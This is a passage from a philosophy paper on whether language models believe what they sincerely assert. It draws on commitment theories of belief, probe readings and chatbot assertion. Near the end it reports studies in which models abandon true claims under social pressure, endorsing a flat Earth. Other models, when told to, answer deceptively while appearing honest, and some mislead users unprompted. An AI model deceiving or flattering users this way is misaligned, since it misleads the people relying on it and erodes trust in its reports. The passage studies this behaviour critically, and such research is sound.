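The interviewer probably wouldn't say anything like that. He might look at the table of marks and accept that he had been unfair to women, without recognising any opinion of his own in it. His contrary state is plausibly less than a belief, as Singh allows for some implicit biases. It is more plausible that the shop owner has two beliefs. If so, conflict with a sincere avowal doesn't by itself show that a state isn't a belief, and we also have to know what the state does.

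### Creatures that avow nothing

Animals and infants are a problem for any theory that identifies belief with commitment. A dog that has watched someone put its ball behind the sofa will go there when it wants to play but not when it would rather sleep, so what it has learned about the ball seems to combine with what it wants to guide what it does. Like Moran's cat, the dog seems to have a belief that it can't avow, give reasons for, or accept criticism of.

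Judging by small children, the ability to speak isn't enough for commitment either. Stich observes that toddlers can agree to a statement they believe but often can't answer when asked whether they believe it. A two-year-old who says there are biscuits in the cupboard has made a claim of some sort. But she probably isn't ready to accept criticism for failing to live up to it, as Bilgrami requires, and adults wouldn't hold her responsible for everything it implies.

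A commitment theorist could deny that such creatures have beliefs. Donald Davidson also denied this, but for different reasons, arguing that only creatures with a language can have beliefs. This position is consistent, but we would then need another word for the state that makes the dog hide behind the sofa, and that word would also apply to the states behind much of what adults do.

The alternative is to restrict the theory to the beliefs of reflective adults. Bar-On, in a review of *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, argues that Bilgrami's account is restricted in this way whether or not he wants it to be. She thinks it applies at most to the beliefs and desires that serve as a person's reasons for acting, and leaves out those we may share with animals and young children, such as wanting a piece of fruit or believing there is a tree ahead. Thomas Baldwin, who also thinks of beliefs as commitments,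 accepts that animals use what they perceive to pursue their goals, but adds that it mostly makes no sense to resent them for what they do.

This restriction makes the commitment view much easier to accept, but the view then no longer supports the exclusion claim, just as Singh's theory doesn't if it covers only avowed beliefs. A defender of the exclusion claim might answer that unavowed states are beliefs only in creatures that can't yet avow anything, and that once they can, only avowed states are beliefs. But suppose a one-year-old crawls to the cupboard where her father keeps the biscuits. At four, she sincerely says there are none there, because he has told her so, but she still drags a chair over to it whenever she is hungry. If the state that took her to the cupboard at one was a belief, it is hard to see why a state that does the same thing at four should not be one, merely because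 she can now say something that contradicts it.

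## The claim that a model believes what it asserts

The shop owner puts off renewing her lease and steers her daughter away from the business, and this conduct is the main reason to think she has a second, hidden belief. The model in the bridge example has only answered a question. Someone could therefore agree that the shop owner has two beliefs and still accept the assertion view, which is a claim about models. The argument for it runs as follows:

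1. To believe something is to be committed to its truth.
2. Someone who sincerely asserts something makes that commitment, or expresses one she already has.
3. When a language model answers a question in earnest, its answer is a sincere assertion.
4. So the model believes what it answers.
5. An internal representation that contradicts the answer is not a commitment of the model's.
6. So that representation is not one of the model's beliefs.

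Step 4 is the sufficiency claim and step 6 is the exclusion claim. The argument works only if "commitment" and "sincerely" keep the same meaning throughout. If a commitment is a public status, the lying landlord is a counterexample to step 1. If a commitment is what Singh describes, step 1 is more plausible, but a model's answer isn't enough to show that it has made one. If "sincerely" means more than answering in earnest, step 3 assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove.

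### Who would accept each step

Step 1 claims both that anyone who is committed to something believes it and that anyone who believes something is committed to it. Singh accepts both claims, at least for beliefs a person has avowed. Levi accepts both for one of his three senses of "belief". Bilgrami and Coliva accept only the first, because they also call some dispositions beliefs. Moran would reject the claim that belief always requires a commitment the believer can avow, since his patient believes something she can't avow. Brandom prefers to talk about commitments and avoid the ambiguous word "belief". Schwitzgebel rejects both claims because he thinks a belief is a pattern of dispositions.

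Tebben also rejects it in *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is*. He defines being committed to a claim as being obliged to reason as if it were true and not as if it were false. He agrees that people are often committed to what they believe, but thinks that belief and commitment are distinct and that philosophers have rarely separated them.

*Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, by J. Robert G. Williams, gives an example of someone who is committed to a claim without believing it. Beth insists that the butler didn't murder the gardener, although she has accepted several claims that together imply he did. When Ada points this out, Beth is committed to the butler's guilt but doesn't believe he is guilty. This counts against step 1 if people are committed to everything that follows from what they accept. Singh could reply that Beth has not yet made the more basic kind of commitment,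 in which she would represent the butler as guilty and hold that representation to the standard of truth.

Most of these philosophers would accept some form of step 2. Zheng and colleagues describe assertion as vouching for one's own belief. But people can vouch for beliefs they don't have, so vouching alone doesn't show that the speaker has the belief. Singh and Bilgrami avoid this problem by requiring more of a sincere speaker. Brandom doesn't need sincerity, because in his theory the landlord commits himself even when he lies.

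Levi, Bilgrami, Coliva and Singh developed their theories for people, and the theories don't settle whether a model's answer is a sincere assertion. Zheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is, concluding from tests on twelve models that the models learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

They would also judge step 5 in different ways. Brandom could accept it for the bridge example, because the model has said and done nothing that expresses the contrary claim. Singh would first ask whether the model holds the contrary representation to the standard of truth. Levi would look at the model's other commitments. If the model is also committed to the claim that the bridge's designer was born in 1895, it is committed to denying its own answer, whatever a probe finds.

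### Why the exclusion claim needs more

Step 4 requires only the claim that commitment is enough for belief. Step 6 requires the claim that there is no belief without commitment, which cats, dogs and Moran's patient count against. It also requires step 5, which is about the inside of the model.

The model's answer doesn't by itself rule out a contrary commitment, because people can have commitments that conflict, as Beth does. Coliva rules out such conflicts only when the person knows about both commitments. A defender of the exclusion claim therefore has to show that the model never committed itself to the contrary claim.

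She could try to shorten the argument by saying that a speaker believes something if and only if the speaker is sincerely disposed to affirm it. A model that was disposed to affirm only that the bridge opened before 1900 would then believe that and not its opposite. This gives her both halves of the assertion view, but only because "only if" already assumes that nobody has beliefs they wouldn't affirm. Moran's patient would again be a counterexample.

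### The case for the assertion view

Suppose a guidebook writer asks the model whether the bridge is Victorian and relies on its "yes" when she describes it that way. If she later sees a plaque that dates the bridge to 1904, she can ask the model to explain its answer, and the model may defend the answer or withdraw it. She can do none of this with the probe score, which she has never seen. Even if a researcher showed it to her, she could not reasonably ask the model to justify a claim it had never made.

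People can also learn things from objects that believe nothing, as when tracks in the snow show which animals have passed. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a dictionary carries information about the world but doesn't seem to know anything about it. A model's internal representation may likewise carry information without being a belief if nobody is committed to it. If a librarian sincerely says that a bridge opened before 1900, and a local history she hasn't read on the shelf behind her gives the date as 1904, she doesn't have a second belief that contradicts her answer.

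A further, practical argument is that everyone can see what the model printed, whereas the measures of confidence that Tran compared gave different results for the same conversations. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that look inside a model for states like belief are too fragile for that purpose, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. If they are right, what a model says should carry more weight than a single probe reading. But behaviour includes more than one answer, so their argument doesn't make any single answer decisive.

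These are good reasons to hold a model, or the company that supplies it, to what it says. They are weaker reasons to think the model believes what it says, since the tenant also relies on the landlord's word and can challenge it. The comparison with a book is also limited, because an internal representation may affect what a model says, while an unread book doesn't affect what the librarian says. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes use among its four criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

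No published work appears to defend both halves of the assertion view for language models, although one may exist. Several philosophers defend something close to the sufficiency claim, and some of their arguments give limited support to the exclusion claim.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose a method, the Minimal Assent Connection, for calculating how strongly a model believes something from the probabilities of its possible answers. The basic idea is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and take the probability of "yes" as its credence in p.

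They refine this in two ways. To allow for the different words a model might use, they add up the probabilities of every way of assenting and call the total as(p), then do the same for every way of dissenting to get ds(p). They also leave out evasive replies, such as a refusal to discuss the matter, much as the simpler calculation with "yes" and "no" leaves out other tokens. The model's credence in p is then:

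cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In the bridge example, "yes" has a probability of 0.9. If "no" has the other 0.1, the model's credence that the bridge opened before 1900 is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Suppose instead that "it did" has a probability of 0.03, "no" has 0.04, "it didn't" has 0.01, and evasive replies have the remaining 0.02. Then as(p) is 0.93 and ds(p) is 0.05, so the credence is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. The credence is at least 0.9 however the model distributes the other 0.1, and the calculation doesn't use the probe's score.

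The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. If someone asks the same model whether the bridge did *not* open before 1900, it might assent with a credence of 0.3. Its credences in the claim and its denial would then add up to more than 1. Hofweber and colleagues would regard this as a failure of rationality in the model, not a flaw in their definition.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think assent is enough for belief, because they take a belief to be an internal state that is defective if it is false. They argue that a model that has only been through pretraining has no such states, because its states are supposed to help it predict text. A false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text well. But if developers then train the model with human ratings that reward truthful answers, its internal states can also acquire the function of being true,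 and so become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that raters reward what they themselves think is true.

This resembles Singh's theory, except that the believer need not apply the standard of truth herself. A model's states can be subject to that standard because of how developers trained the model, so the model need not commit itself to anything. On this view, the pattern behind the 0.1 could also be a belief, if training had shaped it to help the model answer truthfully.

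Hofweber and colleagues say that their formula measures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers. It would fail for a model that had learned to lie, because the model's answers would contradict its beliefs. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to make sense of a model's beliefs apart from its answers, but they don't rule such beliefs out, so the exclusion claim remains unsupported.

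### Cappelen and Dever's argument from what models do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and correctly answers that it is Paris. They then rely on the general principles that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, and that things that act have intentions and goals.

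Cappelen and Dever consider an opponent who agrees that a model answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the capital. They reply that we find out what people know by asking them, and that without knowledge the model's long run of correct answers would look like a fluke. This reply isn't fully convincing. A good dictionary is also reliable without knowing anything, and nobody thinks its reliability is a fluke, because we know how its compilers made it. Cappelen and Dever can answer that a dictionary doesn't understand questions, but then their argument depends on the observation that a model does understand them.

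They defend that observation by saying that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and they would put our reliability well above 99 per cent. But that record comes mostly from judging people, animals and objects that don't talk. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, which would make those judgements less reliable as evidence.

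The argument from knowledge also doesn't cover false answers. If the bridge opened in 1904, the model doesn't know that it opened before 1900, so we can't infer from such knowledge that the model believes it. Cappelen and Dever suggest a more direct account, which they call a toy model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs. On this model, ChatGPT is disposed to say something because of its training, and believes it because it is disposed to say it. What a person finds plausible to say usually reflects a belief she formed in some other way, but they suggest that ChatGPT needs no such underlying state.

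They compare this with our sense of grammar. A sentence can strike us as ungrammatical before we can say why, and we treat this impression as evidence, although it comes from long exposure to the language. They think a model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way might similarly give the model evidence about the world. They leave open whether differences between a model's training and ours spoil the comparison.

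The toy model comes very close to the sufficiency claim, but it leaves out commitment. Cappelen and Dever also insist that their main argument is about evidence, not about what mental states consist in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good evidence that he is the murderer, though he could be innocent. Similarly, a model's answer can be strong evidence of what the model believes and still mislead us, a possibility that the assertion view rules out for sincere answers.

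Their view of internal states gives the exclusion claim some support. They argue that finding an internal representation in a model isn't enough to establish that it has a mental state. For example, researchers can work out which image would most strongly activate some part of a network that identifies animals. If the image looks to them like a dog's snout, they may conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the researchers supplied the description "dog's snout", and something about the network would have to make it correct. If someone's neurons lit up in the shape of Argentina whenever she thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that she was thinking about Argentina.

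The same gap exists for a truth probe, which learns from labels that people supply. The probe's output of 0.1 therefore doesn't show by itself that the model believes the bridge opened in 1900 or later. But Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings, combined with further philosophical argument, could show what a model represents or thinks. They object to a quick inference from a representation to a belief. A defender of the exclusion claim has to show that no inference from a representation to a belief, quick or not, could succeed when the representation contradicts the answer.

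Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use Brandom's theory to explain how a model's words can have meaning. In this theory, meaning comes from norms and the inferences that connect sentences, not from inner pictures of the world. A defender of step 3 could use this account to explain how a model's answer can make a claim. But Arai and Tsugawa deliberately stay neutral about whether models have mental content, so they don't say that a model believes what it claims.

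### Which answer settles what a model believes

A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the assertion view has at least three versions. In the first, a single printed answer determines what the model believes. In the second, the model believes the answer to which it gives the highest probability, even if it prints a different one. The third and most demanding version requires stable assent, meaning that the model would give the same answer across different wordings of the question.

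Each invented model in this table was asked whether the bridge opened before 1900. The fourth column gives its most probable answers to three rewordings of the question, such as "Was the bridge already open at the end of 1899?" The last three columns show what each version implies the model believes.

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Printed answer | Answers to rewordings | Single answer | Most probable answer | Stable assent |
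|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | Yes, yes, yes | Before 1900 | Before 1900 | Before 1900 |
| B | 0.9 | No | Yes, yes, yes | Not before 1900 | Before 1900 | Before 1900 |
| C | 0.9 | Yes | Yes, no, no | Before 1900 | Before 1900 | Neither |
| D | 0.6 | No | Yes, no, no | Not before 1900 | Before 1900 | Neither |

Model B printed "no" because the software's random draw happened to pick an unlikely token. The single-answer version implies that the model believed the bridge did not open before 1900, although it would probably have printed "yes" if asked again. This version fits the commitment argument best, since the user relies on the printed answer and can challenge it, but it makes belief depend on a random draw.

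The most-probable-answer version avoids this result and is the closest to the Minimal Assent Connection. But a probability is not an assertion. Model B never told its user that the bridge opened before 1900, so she can't hold it to that claim. Most users never see the 0.9 either, so someone who adopts this version can't dismiss the probe score just because it is hidden inside the model.

Stable assent is the most plausible basis for saying that a model believes something, and Schwitzgebel suggests a similar test. He thinks genuine belief involves conscious experience, so he introduces the term "belief*" for what a system has if it behaves as a believer would, whether or not it is conscious. On his test, to have the belief* that p, a language model must consistently say that p when asked directly. It should also frequently say things that fit with p when p bears on another topic. He doesn't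 think the system's internal design matters. If an alien with a completely different kind of brain reacted to plaid dungarees just as a person who finds them hideous does, we would naturally say it shared that person's belief.

This version needs a much weaker link between belief and any one assertion, and it makes the exclusion claim harder to defend. Suppose model A always says the bridge opened before 1900 but, when asked the bridge's age, says it is "just over a hundred years old". A bridge of that age would have opened in the 1920s. If the pattern behind the probe's 0.1 produces the answer about age, that pattern affects what the model says about the bridge, and by Schwitzgebel's test the model no longer clearly has the belief* that the bridge opened before 1900.

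## Whether a model can commit itself to what it says

The argument for the assertion view assumes that the model's "yes" to the guidebook writer is a sincere assertion, by which the model commits itself to what it says. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can assert anything. If it can, we also need to know who or what would be committed, and whether models behave as if they were committed.

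### Function and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for being able to assert something. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, roughly meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

Butlin and Viebahn think the outputs of a base model have no descriptive function, for much the same reason that Hofweber and colleagues think such a model has no beliefs. Fine-tuning the model to give correct answers may give its outputs that function, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction a model, even a fine-tuned one.

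Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that a sanction on this account requires that listeners track how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots do fairly well on the first two, since users notice which ones get things right, and human ratings during training shape what a chatbot later says. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that nothing is good or bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. To have interests, it would probably need to be conscious or care about something, and they see little reason to think that current models meet either condition.

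They support this with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, yet it doesn't seem to assert anything about the temperature.

This is true of the thermometer, but its lack of interests may not be the reason. It also can't explain a reading, work out what follows from it, or take it back when someone points out that the sun was shining on the glass. A chatbot can do all of this passably. To show that interests make the difference, we would need a speaker that lacked interests but did everything else an asserter does. A chatbot comes close, but people disagree about whether it asserts anything.

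Someone could avoid the condition about sanctions by rejecting the theory of assertion behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative accounts, on which norms are essential to assertion, from descriptive ones. But if she adopted the simple account that to assert something is to express a belief, she would have to show that the model has beliefs before she could say that it asserts anything, so she couldn't use its assertions to show that it has beliefs.

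Interests also matter more for some kinds of commitment than for others. Brandom's kind depends on how other people treat the speaker, so the guidebook writer can hold the model to its answer whether or not the model has anything to lose. Bilgrami's kind requires a readiness to accept criticism and try to do better, and it is hard to see how something that cared about nothing could try. Singh's kind requires the speaker to hold its own representation to the standard of truth, and a descriptive function that comes from the developers doesn't guarantee that the model does so.

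### Asserting by degrees

If a toddler says "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today, she has done something like asserting that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of a full asserter, or has them only in a limited way. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are proto-asserters too, although not in the same way as toddlers.

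They give three reasons for taking the idea of chatbot assertion seriously:

- Chatbots give people information, and people keep using them partly because they do.
- Chatbots seem to do different things with words. Users complain if a chatbot makes up a fact in answer to a question, but not if it makes one up in a story they asked for.
- Chatbots defend and explain what they say, mostly avoid contradicting it in the next breath, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported. They do this imperfectly, but far better than a talking clock.

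The usual objections are that chatbots don't understand what they say, have no beliefs or intentions, can't track what their listeners think, and have nothing at stake. Williams and Bayne reply that each objection shows at most that chatbots have the relevant feature only partly. A blind person can partly grasp what "red" means by knowing how the word relates to other words, and a chatbot may grasp many words in a similar way. As for intentions, researchers have found internal states that switch a model to a particular task, such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital. These states may serve some of the functions that intentions serve in people.

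Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree. A person, for example, has either promised to come to dinner or not. But if assertion is also all or nothing, there must be a moment when a child first becomes able to assert something, even if nobody could identify it. Williams and Bayne find it more plausible that the ability develops piece by piece, and this seems right for children.

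Their proposal is too weak to support the assertion view. If the model only partly asserts that the bridge opened before 1900, it follows at most that the model partly believes this. That conclusion is closer to Schwitzgebel's view of conflicted people than to the sufficiency claim.

It also makes the exclusion claim harder to defend. To show that chatbots have something like beliefs, Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns in two models' activations that tracked whether statements were true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So part of the case for chatbot assertion rests on the kind of internal state that a truth probe is meant to detect. Anyone who relies on that case can't dismiss all such states as mere information.

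### Respect for the listener

A woman who tells a stranger when the last train leaves normally considers what he needs to know and tries to get it right for him. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* calls this discursive respect, a disposition to give a conversational partner's goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to speak accordingly. It need not involve admiration. A boxer respects his opponent's left hook in a related sense, because ignoring it would be dangerous.

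The paper uses this idea to argue that models can't assert:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
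6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Step 2 is the most surprising, because chatbots seem to try hard to find out what their users want. The argument for it is based on reciprocity. In a joint activity, someone who benefits from a partner's consideration and shows none in return is mooching, so people owe respect to partners who respect them. If language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect. Since we don't owe them respect, they must not have discursive respect for us.

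Someone who thinks that models do weigh their users' goals could instead conclude that we owe models some respect. Someone else might find that conclusion absurd and reject the principle that such a disposition always earns respect in return. The argument will therefore persuade mainly people who accept the principle and are already sure that we owe models nothing.

A defender of chatbots might also claim that models have "quasi-respect", which plays the same role in conversation as respect but lacks its moral implications. The paper replies that these implications are part of what respect contributes, so nothing without them could replace it. This reply succeeds only if listeners need a speaker's respect to learn from her. But Freiman and Miller point out that passengers learn as much from an airport announcement made by a computer as from one made by an employee.

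Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models can't commit themselves. The paper reserves "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, but allows that someone might use the word for a wider range of statements. A model's answer could be an assertion only in this wider sense and still give the model the kind of public standing Brandom describes. Singh's kind of commitment doesn't need a listener, so it can't require respect for one.

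### Who answers for a false statement

If a friend says that the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, she owes an apology or an excuse to the person she told, not to everyone. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that most speech acts create directed commitments like this, which one person owes to another. So when a chatbot says something false, somebody should owe its user an explanation, but nobody seems to.

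Philip Nickel thinks the responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. When she asks for it, she is making her father's request. On this proxy view, a company or its engineers speak through the chatbot.

Löhr agrees that this is how people order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. If socks arrive instead, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But he imagines a later version, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. She asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to a cold dinner, or it tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't. Amazon can reply that it sold her a device that makes mistakes while it learns, and that its engineers can neither foresee nor control everything the device says. Löhr concludes that we must either accept that chatbots don't really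 speak and that we have no words for what they do, or broaden our idea of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it, which is the option he prefers.

His examples depend heavily on a device that is still learning. A company is easier to blame when it releases a finished model that gives every customer the same false answer about the bridge. Löhr also accepts that a new law can fill a gap in responsibility. If a government made companies answerable for everything their chatbots say, the guidebook writer would have someone to complain to, but we would know no more about what the model believes.

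In any case, the proxy view would attribute the belief to the wrong party. If anyone who sincerely asserts something believes it, and the company asserts through the model that the bridge opened before 1900, then the company believes it, even if none of its employees has ever heard of the bridge.

Butlin and Viebahn give another reason to doubt that chatbot speech can be explained by treating chatbots as proxies. Some proxies only read out a script, and so assert nothing themselves. Others, such as a press officer answering questions in her own words, do assert something, because they make claims about what their employer thinks. A chatbot that composes its own answers is more like the press officer, so it would need whatever abilities she needs to make assertions.

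Löhr's choice between full responsibility and no speech at all may also be too stark. Marsili proposes that a machine's utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel that chatbots both do and don't assert things. The three meanings of commitment fit this proposal well, because a chatbot could have the public standing of someone who has made a claim without any readiness to live up to it.

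### The network, the conversation or the character

Suppose the guidebook writer tells the model about the plaque dated 1904, and the model withdraws its answer. At the same moment, a schoolboy in another conversation asks the same model about the bridge, and it tells him the bridge opened before 1900. Whether the model has contradicted itself depends on what we count as the speaker.

If the speaker is the trained network, it contradicted itself by taking back a claim in one conversation while making it in another. It would do this constantly, because it takes part in many conversations at once. It is also hard to say how the network changed its mind, since a conversation normally doesn't change its weights.

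Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories for work and another for home. On this view, the writer and the schoolboy are talking to different entities, and neither entity has contradicted itself.

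This suits Brandom's idea of keeping score, because the writer can challenge the same entity that made the claim to her, and it can remember what it said. It fits less well with the idea of sanctions. If she marks the answer as wrong, her rating may help to change the weights, but that would affect entities that never spoke to her, in later conversations, and leave the one that misled her uncorrected.

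The same distinction affects the probe in the bridge example. If the researcher measured the 0.1 by feeding the claim to the network in a fresh run, she measured it outside the writer's conversation. On Chalmers's view, the "yes" and the 0.1 might then belong to different entities, so there would be no conflict within a single believer. This would help the exclusion claim, but would no longer do so once someone took the measurement during the conversation.

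Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. In the abstract of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he describes them as "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves room for genuine minds. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of the conversation and leaves out experience. If Butlin and Viebahn are right about interests, this omission matters for commitment, because keeping a record of a conversation doesn't give anything a stake in what it says.

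The remaining candidate is the character that the model plays. A user can ask the model to play a Victorian engineer who boasts about his new bridge, and nobody takes his boasts as evidence of what the model believes. But developers also trained the model to produce the helpful assistant that answers ordinary questions. If the assistant is just another character, then answering in earnest is only playing the usual part.

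Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking to a chatbot as a form of make-believe. If he is right, the assistant is committed to its answer only within the story, as Sherlock Holmes is committed to his deductions. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop for make-believe. They think the two really differ in what they can do.

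A character need not be a fiction, however. We might think of the assistant as a set of tendencies that the network acquired in training and shows in any conversation where nobody asks for a different role. This would explain why the assistant usually gives the writer and the schoolboy the same answer. But it would also make the assistant answerable for both conversations, so it would have contradicted itself about the bridge. And if the character consists of tendencies, a single answer is weak evidence of what it believes.

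### Judging what another speaker can say

If models treated their own claims as commitments, we might expect them to notice what is absurd about Moorean sentences. Zheng and colleagues tested whether twelve models do, using 200 propositions. They told each model that Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences more often than flat contradictions but less often than ordinary sentences, as people do.

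Zheng and colleagues then kept Robin's words the same but had her read the first half from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, which means that the model writes out a train of thought before it answers, the share of "yes" answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points. It rose by 40 points with reasoning off. Two controls suggest that this wasn't just because the classroom made everything sound more acceptable:

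| What Robin says | Change with reasoning | Change without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The paradoxical sentence, its first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| An ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

So the models do distinguish asserting from reading aloud. They were less consistent when the researchers asked about the same twelve situations in two ways. Each model first rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation, then how likely she was to be in each situation given what she had said.

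In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but believes the opposite. For example, she has read the engineers' report that a glass walkway is safe but still thinks it will give way. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." But when they were told that she had said the sentence they ruled out, many of them judged that she could be in that situation. With reasoning on, models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which they had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, they accepted between 2 and 34 per cent.

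Zheng and colleagues concluded from this mismatch, and from the models' written reasoning, that the models had learned only a fact about sentences. Two of the four model families mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of that reasoning.

All of these are judgements about Robin. Even for the speaker's side, the researchers asked what Robin would say, not what the model would say for itself. A model could answer every question correctly without being committed to its own claims, as a historian can describe the rules of duelling without being bound by them. It might also answer badly and still stand behind its claims, as most people do without being able to explain Moore's paradox. To test a model's commitments, researchers need to start with a claim the model itself has made.

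### Keeping to a claim under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, challenged models on their own assertions. They chose five claims that they expected a believer to protect because much else depends on them or fits with them: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution happened, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. A user contradicted each claim, and the model corrected the user. The user then pressed the model over a twenty-turn conversation, using a different tactic each time.

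Some tactics appealed to friendship and trust. Others questioned whether a model can know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. None offered evidence about the claim itself. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

In tests of eight models in October 2025, every one gave way, typically within three to eight turns. One user asked a DeepSeek model to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us", and it replied that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o accepted a flat Earth and described how ships and sunsets would look from it.

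The eight successor models tested in February 2026 held out better. Some rejected appeals to friendship and kept to their answers even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But all of them eventually gave way, usually to arguments about their own standing. A model would first agree that its confidence only reflected patterns in its training data, then accept that this applied to the claim in question, and finally withdraw the claim. None took the obvious alternative of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument and keeping to its claim anyway.

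These results show that the models could give way, but not how often. A model counted as giving way at a particular turn if it did so in at least one of five conversations, and the published chart doesn't separate models that endorsed the falsehood from those that only suspended judgement. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people in the same conversations, and after fifteen turns some people might also agree that the Earth is flat just to end the conversation. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model may have been humouring the user without saying so.

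A speaker who backs down may still have been committed to the original claim. Maya took back what she said about the ferry when Tom told her that the timetable was out of date, as a committed speaker should. But Tom's reason was relevant to the ferry, whereas a request for trust is irrelevant to the shape of the Earth. If a model says that the Earth is flat only for the sake of friendship, and takes friendship to be irrelevant to whether it is flat, it hasn't made a commitment of Singh's kind. Its earlier statement that the Earth is round might still have expressed one.

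A model's retreat from a claim is harder to interpret when it is responding to a sceptical argument. A philosophy student who can't prove that she isn't dreaming may say in a seminar that she suspends judgement, but if she then leaves in time to catch her bus, she shows that she still believes it is coming. The models in these conversations only talked, so they had no comparable way to show what they still took to be true.

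The experiment is most difficult for the version of the assertion view on which a single answer settles belief. On that version, if each reply was sincere, the DeepSeek model believed that the Earth was round at the start of the conversation and flat a few turns later, although it had learned nothing about the Earth in between. The version that requires stable assent could deny that the model held either belief.

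### Defending an answer and thinking it true

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate, on a scale from 0.05 to 0.95, how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged, regardless of whether it was true. The paper calls the first rating belief and the second commitment, but "truth rating" and "defence rating" are safer names, since both are the model's own reports about its answer.

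In one test, the researchers gave three models a series of ethical dilemmas and told them to answer falsely while appearing honest. In a variant, they also told the models to report the highest confidence they could justify. A further model checked which answers were deceptive, and the averages for those answers were:

| Model | Appear honest: truth rating | Appear honest: defence rating | Maximum confidence: truth rating | Maximum confidence: defence rating |
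|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

A request for more confidence therefore raised the defence ratings substantially, but not the truth ratings. The same pattern appeared more weakly when nobody had asked for a falsehood. When two other sets of questions put the models under pressure or gave them conflicting motives, Qwen and GLM sometimes misled the user without being asked to. For these misleading answers, the average defence rating was 0.03 to 0.31 higher than the average truth rating. For the other answers, the average truth rating was at least as high as the average defence rating.

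The instructions weren't the only cause of the low truth ratings. When Qwen and GLM rated the uninstructed answers again in a fresh conversation, they gave the deceptive ones averages of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81. Fine-tuning Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices raised its defence ratings for deceptive answers by about 0.1 on both sets of questions but hardly changed its truth ratings.

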